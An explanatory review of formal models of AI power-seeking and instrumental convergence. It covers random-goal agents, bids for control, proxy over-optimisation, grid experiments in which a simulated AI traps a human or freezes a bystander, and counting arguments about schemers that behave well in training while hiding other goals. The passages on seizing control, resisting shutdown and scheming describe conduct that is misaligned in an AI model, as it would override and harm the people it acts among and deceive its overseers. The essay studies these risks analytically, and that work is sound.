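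Suppose option A leads to one world for certain, option B to one of two equally likely worlds, and option C to one of four. If each world's score has a standard deviation of 1, the expected utilities have standard deviations of 1, 0.71 and 0.5. In general, an option's standard deviation is the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. With normal scores, A is the best option 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%, the same percentages as in Gallow's illustration. If only two of the options are compared, each is still equally likely to be the better one.

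The effect is modest, and he proves a limit on its strength. With n options in a grand world, each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. He also doubts that the effect favours anything on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own cognition may find it harder to foresee what it will do afterwards, so improvement could leave more to chance. A plan to exterminate humanity would depend on how people responded, which is also hard to predict. Even an option that is likelier than the alternatives can still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom say either.

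### Sequences of choices

In a game that Gallow calls "Take or Wait", the agent sees a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. In a version with five prizes, the agent must take the last if it has refused the others. Each prize is the agent's favourite with probability 1/5, so it waits on the first day with probability 80%. With 100 prizes, it waits on the first day with probability 99%, the same as the probability of avoiding the off switch in the world with 100 end states.

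How rational agents should plan ahead is controversial, so he checks two theories. A "resolute" agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do later and picks the best first step given that prediction. The two can behave very differently. In one example, a perfect predictor has already given an agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand one back. An agent that learns the prediction before choosing has no reason to hand one back, so a sophisticated agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what the predictor foresaw will give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it, and ends up with 9. A resolute agent hands one back as planned and ends up with 99. In Take or Wait, however, both kinds of agent favour waiting.

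The same reasoning explains why agents tend to preserve their desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes. It keeps its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If the outcomes' scores are independent and follow the same distribution, the agent changes its desires only when the third outcome scores highest, which happens a third of the time. If it cares only about whether it gets *a* or *b*, and flips a coin when indifferent, it keeps its desires 75% of the time. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Their claim is compatible with this result, which is only a tendency.

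An agent with random goals can favour an option that leads to more choices even when that option risks its death. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With normally distributed scores, an agent with random goals plays in the first round about 64% of the time if there are at most two rounds, and half the time if there is only one.

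This example depends heavily on the grand-world assumption. The agent plays more than half the time because the model treats surviving one round, surviving two and never playing as different worlds with unrelated scores. An agent that cared only about whether it ended up alive or dead would play exactly when it preferred death, which is half the time regardless of the number of rounds. The extra 14 percentage points come from dividing survival into several worlds, just as dividing the status quo by the position of a grain of sand made the agent more likely to choose it.

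### Why Gallow sees no general drive for power

Gallow thinks that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful only in the way that free birthday candles are. If it means having more options, it isn't always useful, since choosing among them takes longer and having them can make others resentful.

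Like Thorstad, he distinguishes having power from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with only minor drawbacks. But a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires, which are supposed to be unknown.

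He also does not think that a tendency to favour more choices gives an agent with random goals a clear reason to get rid of people, who might threaten its later choices but might also add to them.

Commenters on Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, disputed the step from this model to the conclusion that most of Bostrom's list fails. One objected that none of the decisions in the draft included moves such as improving technology or gathering resources. In a richer world that did, the commenter expected most random agents to make such moves early and use the extra control later. Gallow replied that more plans in such a case begin with a move that opens up choices, which favours those moves, but that these plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He did not know which effect would be stronger.

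The commenter answered that when an agent makes a series of choices, the even odds hold between any two complete plans, but instrumental convergence depends on the first move. Almost every optimal plan could begin with "improve technology" even if any two plans are equally likely to beat each other. In Take or Wait, taking the first prize has even odds against each of the other four plans, yet the agent waits 80% of the time. To remove both competing tendencies, the commenter also proposed a simpler, deterministic world in which every move leaves the same number of actions open. An agent changes the state of this world in steps of 0.01, or in steps of 0.1 after improving its technology. The commenter still expected most agents with random goals to improve their technology early.

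Whether a randomly drawn goal favours larger steps depends on how it is drawn. If each history of the world is scored independently, a first move has no advantage over another that leaves as many histories open, and larger steps have no value in themselves. The commenter's draw gives similar histories similar scores, so an agent that can move further can reach much better histories. Two other commenters also objected to independent scores, because real agents value similar worlds similarly. I think this is the more damaging criticism of the model, since technology and resources are useful mainly to agents whose goals have some structure of this kind.

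### Tarsney's random agents

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the draw. His agents also maximise expected utility, and there are finitely many final outcomes, at least three. A random utility function has to come from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping scores between outcomes does not change how likely a utility function is.
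- It is *regular*, meaning that it rules out no region of possible utility functions, however small, as long as the region has some volume.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*, meaning that the agent has zero probability of valuing every outcome equally.

The conditions express ignorance about everything except that the agent has some goal. Scores need not be independent or follow any particular curve.

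Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of a tree's branches. When a random agent chooses between two branches, the ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to take the higher branch as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to take the higher branch, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

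He defines power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One branch gives more power than another by *inclusion* if it offers every lottery the other does and more. It gives more power by *interiority* if it also leaves room to shift probability in every direction from each of the other branch's lotteries. The two "permuted" versions require only that the corresponding condition hold after some relabelling of the outcomes.

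The trees below have three outcomes, A, B and C, and the numbers in brackets are their probabilities in that order. The percentages apply when the scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| More power by | Weaker branch | Stronger branch | Random agent takes the stronger branch | Convergence in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Choose A or B | Choose A, B or C | 67% | Strict |
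| Interiority | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Raise any one outcome to 0.4, leaving the others at 0.3 | 100% | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | Choose (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | 50% | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Start from (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), add 0.08 to any outcome and take 0.04 from each of the others | 60% | Strict |

In the inclusion tree, the agent prefers the stronger branch only if C is its favourite, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise it is indifferent and flips a coin. In Tarsney's own tree for permuted inclusion, the stronger branch has an extra lottery, but this never changes which branch the agent takes, because an agent that prefers A to B always takes the weaker branch and one that prefers B to A always takes the stronger.

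He uses the results to defend parts of Bostrom's list. If a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same results as if it had been destroyed, survival can add lotteries but not remove any. The same is true of free information, because the agent can ignore it. More money or computing power may improve the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, which is close to interiority. He admits that these arguments are heavily idealised, and that real options almost always involve trade-offs, so inclusion and interiority will seldom rank those options.

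### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that, under his three conditions, no definition of power that ranks every pair of branches can be even weakly convergent.

His proof uses a tree that works for any number of outcomes. With three outcomes, one branch lets the agent veto an outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. The other branch lets it boost an outcome to probability 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. Suppose the agent scores its best outcome at 1, its worst at 0 and the middle one at x. Vetoing the worst gives an expected utility of (1 + x)/2, and boosting the best gives (3 + x)/5.

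| Middle outcome's score | Veto the worst | Boost the best | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Boost |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Either |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Veto |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Veto |

An agent with a relatively high middle score vetoes to protect itself from its worst outcome, and one with a relatively low middle score boosts to get a better chance of its favourite. With independent uniform scores, the middle score is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so the agent boosts a third of the time. But the three conditions also allow a distribution that, 99% of the time, gives 1 to a single random outcome and 0 to the rest, and otherwise uses independent uniform scores. The agent then boosts more than 99% of the time. If those scores of 1 and 0 are swapped, it vetoes more than 99% of the time.

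Any numerical measure of power therefore mispredicts which branch some random agents will prefer. One measure Tarsney considers takes the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes and averages it over all the sets. The veto branch scores 0.69 on this measure and the boost branch 0.65, but agents that are hard to please prefer the boost branch.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

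Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser, even one that is easily satisfied, prefers anything else to absolute power. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive.

How much risk an agent would take to gain absolute power still depends on its goal. Suppose the alternative is an equal chance of each of 100 outcomes, and a failed attempt leads to the agent's worst outcome. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 0.01 from the alternative, so it would accept up to a 99% risk of failure. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 expects 0.99, so it would accept a risk of at most 1%.

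Tarsney leaves most such calculations to future work, because they require a particular distribution. Suppose scores in the world with 100 end states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent can either accept the status quo or make a bid for control. A successful bid, with probability q, lets it pick any of the other 99 end states. A failed bid gets the agent destroyed, which has a random score of its own. The best of 99 scores averages 0.99 and the score for destruction averages 0.5, so the expected utility of a bid averages 0.99q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 + 0.49q. Because the status quo's score is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent bids is also 0.5 + 0.49q.

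If bids for power succeed 90% of the time, about 94% of random agents make one. If success gave them a choice of only three end states, 72.5% would. At a 10% chance of success, the two figures fall to 55% and 52.5%, barely more than half. This fits Tarsney's view that we may learn little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can get close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life.

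### Where the two models disagree

Gallow and Tarsney both conclude that instrumental convergence contains some truth, although Gallow calls the thesis mostly false. They seem to disagree partly because they compare different things. Gallow's even odds apply to two single acts or two complete plans, while Tarsney compares branches, which can contain many plans. They also mean different things by a symmetric draw. Gallow's draw is symmetric around the average, so high and low scores are equally common, which rules out populations in which most agents are hard to please. With Gallow's normally distributed scores, about 68% of agents choose veto over boost, so that choice is predictable after all.

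They differ more substantively on whether an agent can care how an outcome came about. Inclusion and interiority require both branches to offer some of the same lotteries. In a grand world the branches never do, because being alive and idle is a different outcome from being dead. Tarsney accepts that preferences about one's own actions would stop any goal from being absolutely convergent. He suspects that weaker tendencies would survive, because someone who doesn't know an agent's goals has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. Take or Wait supports him on this. Even in a grand world, if surviving let an agent choose among nine futures, it would prefer survival to a single alternative 90% of the time, provided all the results were certain and their scores independent.

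Gallow and Tarsney also disagree about information and intelligence. Gallow suspects that a cleverer agent leaves more to chance, while Tarsney argues that free information never removes an option. Suppose a prize the agent wants is in one of two boxes. Looking first raises its chance of getting the prize from 50% to 100%. This leaves less to chance, so both arguments support looking. Gallow's suspicion applies better to an agent whose new abilities would lead it into situations it cannot yet foresee, and neither model shows which case is more typical.

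### What the designer can predict

In the tree with veto and boost, the designer's expected value is the same whether or not the designer knows which branch a random agent will take. Both branches treat the three outcomes alike, so under any symmetric draw each outcome is equally likely in the end, and the designer expects their average value. In the bid for control, the choice of branch matters to the designer because one branch preserves the status quo and the other usually replaces it.

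Suppose again that the designer values the status quo at 0.6, and that either five or 70 of the other 99 end states are worth 1 and the rest 0. If a failed bid destroys only the agent and leaves the status quo in place, the designer can expect the following:

| Chance that a bid succeeds | Agent bids | Designer's expected value if 5 states are worth 1 | Designer's expected value if 70 states are worth 1 |
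|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.570 | 0.606 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.395 | 0.640 |
| 90% | 94% | 0.135 | 0.691 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.056 | 0.706 |

As control gets easier to win, the designer can be more confident that the agent will try to take it, but no more confident about what the agent will do with it. Whether the attempt is bad news therefore still depends on the average value of the 99 end states.

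Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. In this tree, the chance that a random agent bids for power never falls below 50%, so poor odds of success do little to deter it. The designer with five good end states gains much more from making bids fail than from deterring them. Even if every agent made a bid, cutting the chance of success from 90% to 10% would raise that designer's expected value from 0.105 to 0.545.

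## When the agent and the designer share one world

The models so far contain a single agent, and the designer only judges the outcome. In most real situations, the designer also lives in the world the agent acts on and needs some of the same resources. Turner's argument that power-seeking agents would harm people depends on this shared need and on resources being scarce. Models with a second party can show when scarcity leads to harm.

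### From indifference to competition

An agent can harm people it is indifferent to by using up something they need. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, addresses the worry that even harmless goals can have very harmful side effects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, summarises their model. The universe consists of regions, and the agent wants some of them to enter certain states. It can collect resources from any region, including those it doesn't care about, and a highly capable agent nearly always does so if the resources are worth more to it than what it uses up to extract them.

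Suppose an agent wants to fill one region with paperclips and is indifferent to a second region, where people live. The second region contains enough metal for 100 paperclips, and extracting it uses up enough metal for 5. The agent takes the metal because it gains 95 paperclips by doing so. If extraction used up enough metal for 120, the agent would leave the people alone, though it would be just as indifferent to them.

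MIRI concludes that a powerful agent will not leave humans alone unless its utility function gives intrinsic value to the state of the regions where humans live. A random utility function can meet this condition and still fail to protect humans, because it is very unlikely to rank the present state of those regions highest.

### Two agents on a small grid

POWER, the average optimal value over random reward functions, needs a new definition when two agents share an environment, because what one can achieve depends on what the other does. Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, studied games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. He proved that the players' powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only when everyone responds optimally to everyone else. Two chess beginners both have the power to win, since perfect play would beat either of them.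 As they improve, each loses power because the other makes fewer mistakes to exploit. But players in such games are opponents from the start, so this result doesn't show what happens when agents' goals are unrelated.

Harris and Suo (2022) studied unrelated goals in three posts of early toy experiments, the last of which is *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*. A simulated human and a simulated AI move around a grid of cells. Each experiment has four steps:

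1. Draw a reward function for the human and one for the AI. Each gives every joint state, meaning every pair of positions, a score between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly and independently of its other scores.
2. Let the human learn an optimal policy while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's policy, and let the AI learn the best policy against it.
4. Calculate the discounted reward that each then gets from every joint state, and average over many pairs of reward functions.

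The two agents' POWERs are these averages, rescaled in the usual way. Freezing the human's policy represents the assumption that a powerful AI learns so much faster than people that their behaviour seems fixed by comparison.

The smallest grid has three rows and three columns. The agents can share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. If both agents always have the same reward function, their POWERs must have a correlation of 1 across these states, because they receive the same reward at the same time. The human has slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914). The AI has learned to respond to the human, so its freedom of movement is worth more to the human than the human's own.

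When the two reward functions are independent, the correlation falls to about −0.5. The human now has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and less when both are in the centre. Positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

To study cases in between, they gave the AI the human's exact reward function in some draws and an independent one in the rest. The share of identical draws equals the correlation between the human's and the AI's rewards. The correlation between the two agents' POWERs reached zero when this share was about 0.2.

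### A maze with a corridor

The last post repeats the experiment with independent goals in a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 joint states. It also adds a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 states and lets one agent block the other.

| Agents' planning horizon | Correlation of POWERs if agents can share a cell | Correlation if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
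| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the ban on sharing a cell makes the correlation less negative. Each agent loses a possible move when the other is next to it, so both have less POWER in such states and benefit from staying apart.

For far-sighted agents, the ban has the opposite effect. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and an AI near its entrance can trap the human inside. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in the corridor and the AI is two steps away from being able to block the entrance. The human's POWER is much lower in that position. Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. Harris explains in a comment on the first post that the AI has to give up some of its own options to stand at the entrance, so being able to block the human is more valuable than doing it.

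### What the negative correlation measures

A negative correlation means that the human tends to have less POWER in the states where the AI has more. It doesn't show that the human is worse off with this AI than without it, because adding a constant to the human's POWER in every state would leave the correlation unchanged. To measure a loss, one needs the human's POWER in a comparison case, such as the same grid with an AI that still moves at random.

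The posts report the human's POWER for some states. When the agents are short-sighted and can share a cell, it is 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction. When they can't share a cell, the values are 0.640 and 0.651. The order reverses because the AI in the corridor is right next to the human. All four values are above 0.5, the average score of a random state. The first post also maps the POWER of an agent alone in the maze, but that agent's rewards depend only on its own position, so its values aren't directly comparable with these.

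A one-step game shows how the comparison might turn out. The human picks one of two rows and the AI picks one of two columns. The human's score in each of the four cells is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As in the experiments, the human expects the AI to move at random, so the human picks the row with the higher average score. The AI then picks the column it prefers. The last column of the table shows what the human would score by choosing after seeing the AI's move, if the AI anticipates the human's response.

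| AI's goal | Human commits first | Human responds to the AI's move |
|---|---|---|
| None, moves at random | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| Unrelated to the human's | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| Same as the human's | 0.783 | 0.800 |
| Reverse of the human's | 0.450 | 0.533 |

An AI with an unrelated goal does no more harm in this game than one that moves at random, since its choice of column gives no information about the human's scores.

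Yet a negative correlation of POWERs can arise. An AI at a junction has more possible next positions, so each of the human's moves can lead to more joint states. The expected score of each move is then an average over more random numbers, and the best of these averages tends to be lower. Suppose the human has four possible moves, counting staying put, and the AI has three in a corridor and four at a junction. If the human looks only one step ahead, their best move has an expected score of about 0.67 when the AI is in the corridor and 0.65 when it is at the junction, close to the 0.680 and 0.653 that Harris and Suo report. An AI moving at random would produce the same drop, so for short-sighted agents the result seems to come largely from the AI's unpredictability rather than from competition. The trap in the corridor is better evidence of competition, because there the AI gains by taking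 options away from the human.

The result also depends on how the rewards are defined. Each agent's reward depends on both positions, so when the AI moves, the human faces a different set of rewards. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could share cells, neither could affect the other. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, and the correlation across all 81 pairs of positions would be zero. Unrelated goals are therefore not enough to produce misalignment in this world.

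The 0.2 figure is equally specific to the experiment. It applies to an AI that has exactly the human's goal one time in five and an unrelated goal otherwise. An AI whose goal always slightly resembled the human's could have the same reward correlation but very different effects, and Harris and Suo note that the curve depends strongly on how they mix the draws. They say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation.

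### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, measure the designer's loss directly. In their model, the designer values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so some combinations aren't feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives a robot a proxy reward that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

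Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy reward is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher reward.

Suppose people in a valley need food and water. Let x and y be the amounts of food and water relative to what they need, so a negative number is a shortage. Producing one more unit of food uses one unit of water, and x + y can't exceed 4. The designer's utility is U = 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), so extra food or water helps less and less, while a growing shortage does rapidly increasing harm. The valley starts with just enough food and plenty of water. The designer tells a robot to maximise food but doesn't mention water.

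| Food | Water | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.73 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.39 |
| 7 | −3 | −18.09 |

At first the robot does what the designer hoped. By the time food reaches 4, it has undone all the improvement, and every further step leaves people worse off than at the start. It keeps going because each step raises the only thing it measures.

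Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system that serves four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement and takes equally from diversity and well-being, utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5. Utility then falls, ending at about 14.1 if diversity and well-being cannot go below zero.

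### When over-optimisation is certain

The main theorem states when such a decline is unavoidable. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states the designer rates at u or higher be *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or rated below u.

If this condition holds, the designer can't avoid the problem by choosing a better incomplete proxy. For any incomplete proxy and any utility level, however low, the robot eventually reduces the designer's utility to that level or below, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. This is true whatever optimisation algorithm the robot uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if this result holds for every incomplete proxy and every utility level, the set must be compact.

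The valley meets the condition because more food eventually means a water shortage, and the harm from the shortage grows without limit while the benefit from more food shrinks towards zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns like these are enough for the theorem to hold, as long as utility and resource use are each a sum over separate attributes and every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit.

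The floor matters as much as the shape of the utility function. If the water level can't fall below 1, the robot stops with 3 units of food and 1 of water. Utility is then 1.58, less than the best attainable 1.73 but well above the starting value of 0.98. Omitting an attribute does no harm here relative to the starting point, because the robot can't reduce that attribute far enough.

Harm also isn't guaranteed when the designer's utility is linear. If U = 2x + y, where x is food and y is water, the designer gains a net unit of utility each time the robot turns a unit of water into food, and the gains continue for ever. If U = x + 2y, the same robot does unlimited damage. Without compactness, whether the designer suffers depends on which attribute is in the proxy.

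### Random weights on food and water

A random reward function is worse than this model's proxy in one respect, because it can reward a shortage of something it includes, which the proxy never does. Suppose the agent's reward is a weighted sum of food and water, with every direction of the weight vector equally likely, and neither attribute can fall below −3. The feasible states form a triangle, and the agent goes to one of its corners. It chooses plenty of food and a severe water shortage 37.5% of the time, the reverse 37.5%, and severe shortages of both 25%. The designer's utility is about −18 at the first two corners and −38 at the third, for an average of −23.

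With floors of 0 for food and 1 for water, the same agent gives the designer an average utility of 1.12, slightly better than the initial 0.98. In this world too, whether a random reward leads to disaster depends on how far the agent can deplete the things people need.

### Remedies in the model

The simplest remedy is to stop the robot from affecting any attribute that the proxy omits. The designer can then give it a proxy that equals true utility as long as those attributes stay fixed, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. If the valley starts with no spare food, 2 units of spare water and some unused resources, the robot can raise food to 2 without changing the amount of water. But if the valley starts at the resource limit, with 4 units of spare water, the robot cannot add any food. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that it is hard to make a system preserve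 a large and unknown set of attributes.

Another remedy is to let the designer change the proxy or switch off the robot at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of water for a tiny gain in food before the designer can react. The only safe choice is therefore to switch it off immediately.

Regular updates do help if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to for a gain in the proxy. The designer then has to tell it to raise the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. At the start, one unit of resources adds about 1 to utility if it goes into food and 0.02 if it goes into water, so the proxy should include food. At 2 units of each, both sensitivities are 0.14, and the designer should stop the robot. With more than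 two attributes, this method can stop short of the best state.

This improvement is guaranteed only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up and does not interfere with the updates. An agent with a random reward function has no reason to meet either condition, and Turner and colleagues' results suggest it would often resist being switched off.

The strongest result combines both remedies and shows that the process converges on a state that is best for the designer. At each update, the designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds the others constant. The proof assumes that utility has diminishing or constant returns and that the resource constraint has a similarly regular shape.

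### What keeps unrelated goals harmless

If food and water each had their own limit of 2 units, instead of competing for a shared resource, a robot maximising food would raise food to 2 and gain nothing by lowering water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this case by assuming that increasing any attribute always uses up some of a shared resource. Money, energy, land and attention are often shared in this way, so the assumption is plausible for an agent that acts on a large scale. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that sharing finite resources can make the collective outcome unsafe even if each agent is individually aligned.

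Diminishing returns in the designer's utility are part of what makes over-optimisation so harmful. In the agent's own goal, they limit how much it takes, but only if it must give up something it values to take more. Suppose the agent values x units of food at 1 − e^(−x) and gives up a fixed amount of value to produce each unit. If it gives up 0.05 per unit, it stops at about 3 units, and the designer's utility is 1.58. At 0.01 per unit, the agent continues to 4.6 units and the designer's utility falls to 0.16. At 0.001, it produces 6.9 units, and the designer's utility is about −16. A technology that makes extraction easier can therefore make a harmless goal very harmful, even though the goal stays the same.

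A person who can respond may also be able to limit the damage. In the two-by-two game, being able to respond to the AI's move raised the human's average score from 0.617 to 0.667. Harris and Suo's human can't respond, because the human's policy is frozen before the AI starts learning.

### Assistants and bystanders

The most direct recent test measures how an AI's help for one person affects someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulate a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal and get a new one when they reach it. The assistant can move boxes that block their paths, and its training takes no account of the bystander.

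The bystander's *empowerment* is measured as the amount of information that its next three actions give about the state that follows. If every action leads to the same state, empowerment is zero. The bystander counts as disempowered if its discounted empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The grid experiments with POWER did not include this comparison.

The assistant's objective was either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues tested both in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities:

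| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when the assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts even a tiny decrease, so an assistant with no systematic effect would disempower the bystander in roughly half the layouts. Several results are close to that rate, but the 96% is clearly caused by the assistant's objective. The researchers suspect that an assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The assistant that maximises empowerment plans as if the bystander moves at random, which gives it less reason to freeze the bystander.

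Greater capability sometimes reduced harm. Under the empowerment objective, the share of layouts with disempowerment fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that this gave it more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. This fits the point about separate resources, since an agent with more routes to its goal may need fewer of the resources that other people use.

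The choice of baseline again affects what counts as harm. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learns to leave the box there because moving it would never help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so the trained assistant scores as disempowering by comparison. It would not if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

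Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original empowerment objective disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts they used. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic with many bystanders.

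The bystander in these experiments plans its path by a fixed method and never learns from being blocked. Yang and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether disempowerment would persist if the bystander adapted.

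## Whether training produces anything like a random reward

In the models discussed so far, an agent maximises a reward function drawn at random. AI developers instead start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of parameters, and adjust the parameters in small steps until the network does better on examples or tasks. Results about random rewards apply to such a system only if training leaves it with goals that resemble a random draw. The usual reason for thinking it does is a counting argument.

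### Counting goals and counting functions

Carlsmith's version of the counting argument, as quoted in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, concerns "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training while they wait for a chance to pursue some other goal. The argument is that a system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any would give it a reason to behave well. So there are "more" schemers, and other things equal, one should expect training to produce one.

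Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. They consider a network trained to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the 992 problems perfectly. A function picked at random from these would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. By this reasoning, the network should memorise its examples and fail on almost all other problems, yet real networks generalise to new problems. Larger networks should also do worse, because they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

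Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on new data, and the resulting networks were almost perfect on their training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training found a network with similar parameters that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities, so a "random goal" is undefined until one specifies how to draw it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The chance is 1/3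 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

### Counting what training could produce

Some defenders of counting arguments, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training selects parameter settings, and many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a program has 100 bits of space. A rule that takes 20 bits leaves 80 bits free, so 2^80 programs implement it. A rule that takes 60 bits has only 2^40 programs, about a trillion times fewer. The rule for addition is much shorter than a table of arbitrary answers, so this count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

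The parody does not refute the corrected count, but the corrected count no longer implies that a trained system's goal is probably bad just because most goals are. It gives more weight to simple goals that fit the training data, much as Arbital's draw gives more weight to short programs, so we need a further reason to expect those goals to be harmful. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay offered one such reason, arguing that "pick some goal at random" is a shorter specification than "be helpful", and that a clever enough schemer would give the right answers in training whatever goal it had picked.

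Another commenter replied with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on *CoinRun*, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right. When they placed the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin, as intended, even though an enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted the new examples.

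The two commenters had different kinds of learner in mind. In *CoinRun*, an agent with the wrong goal scores worse once the coin moves, so training can correct the goal. If a system already understands that it is in training and wants something in the long term, its score doesn't depend on what it wants. Training then gives no information about the goal, which could be close to a random draw. But the counting argument was meant to show that training produces schemers, and this reply assumes that a schemer already exists. The first commenter accepted that the counting argument provides negligible evidence of doom if scheming can be ruled out on other grounds.

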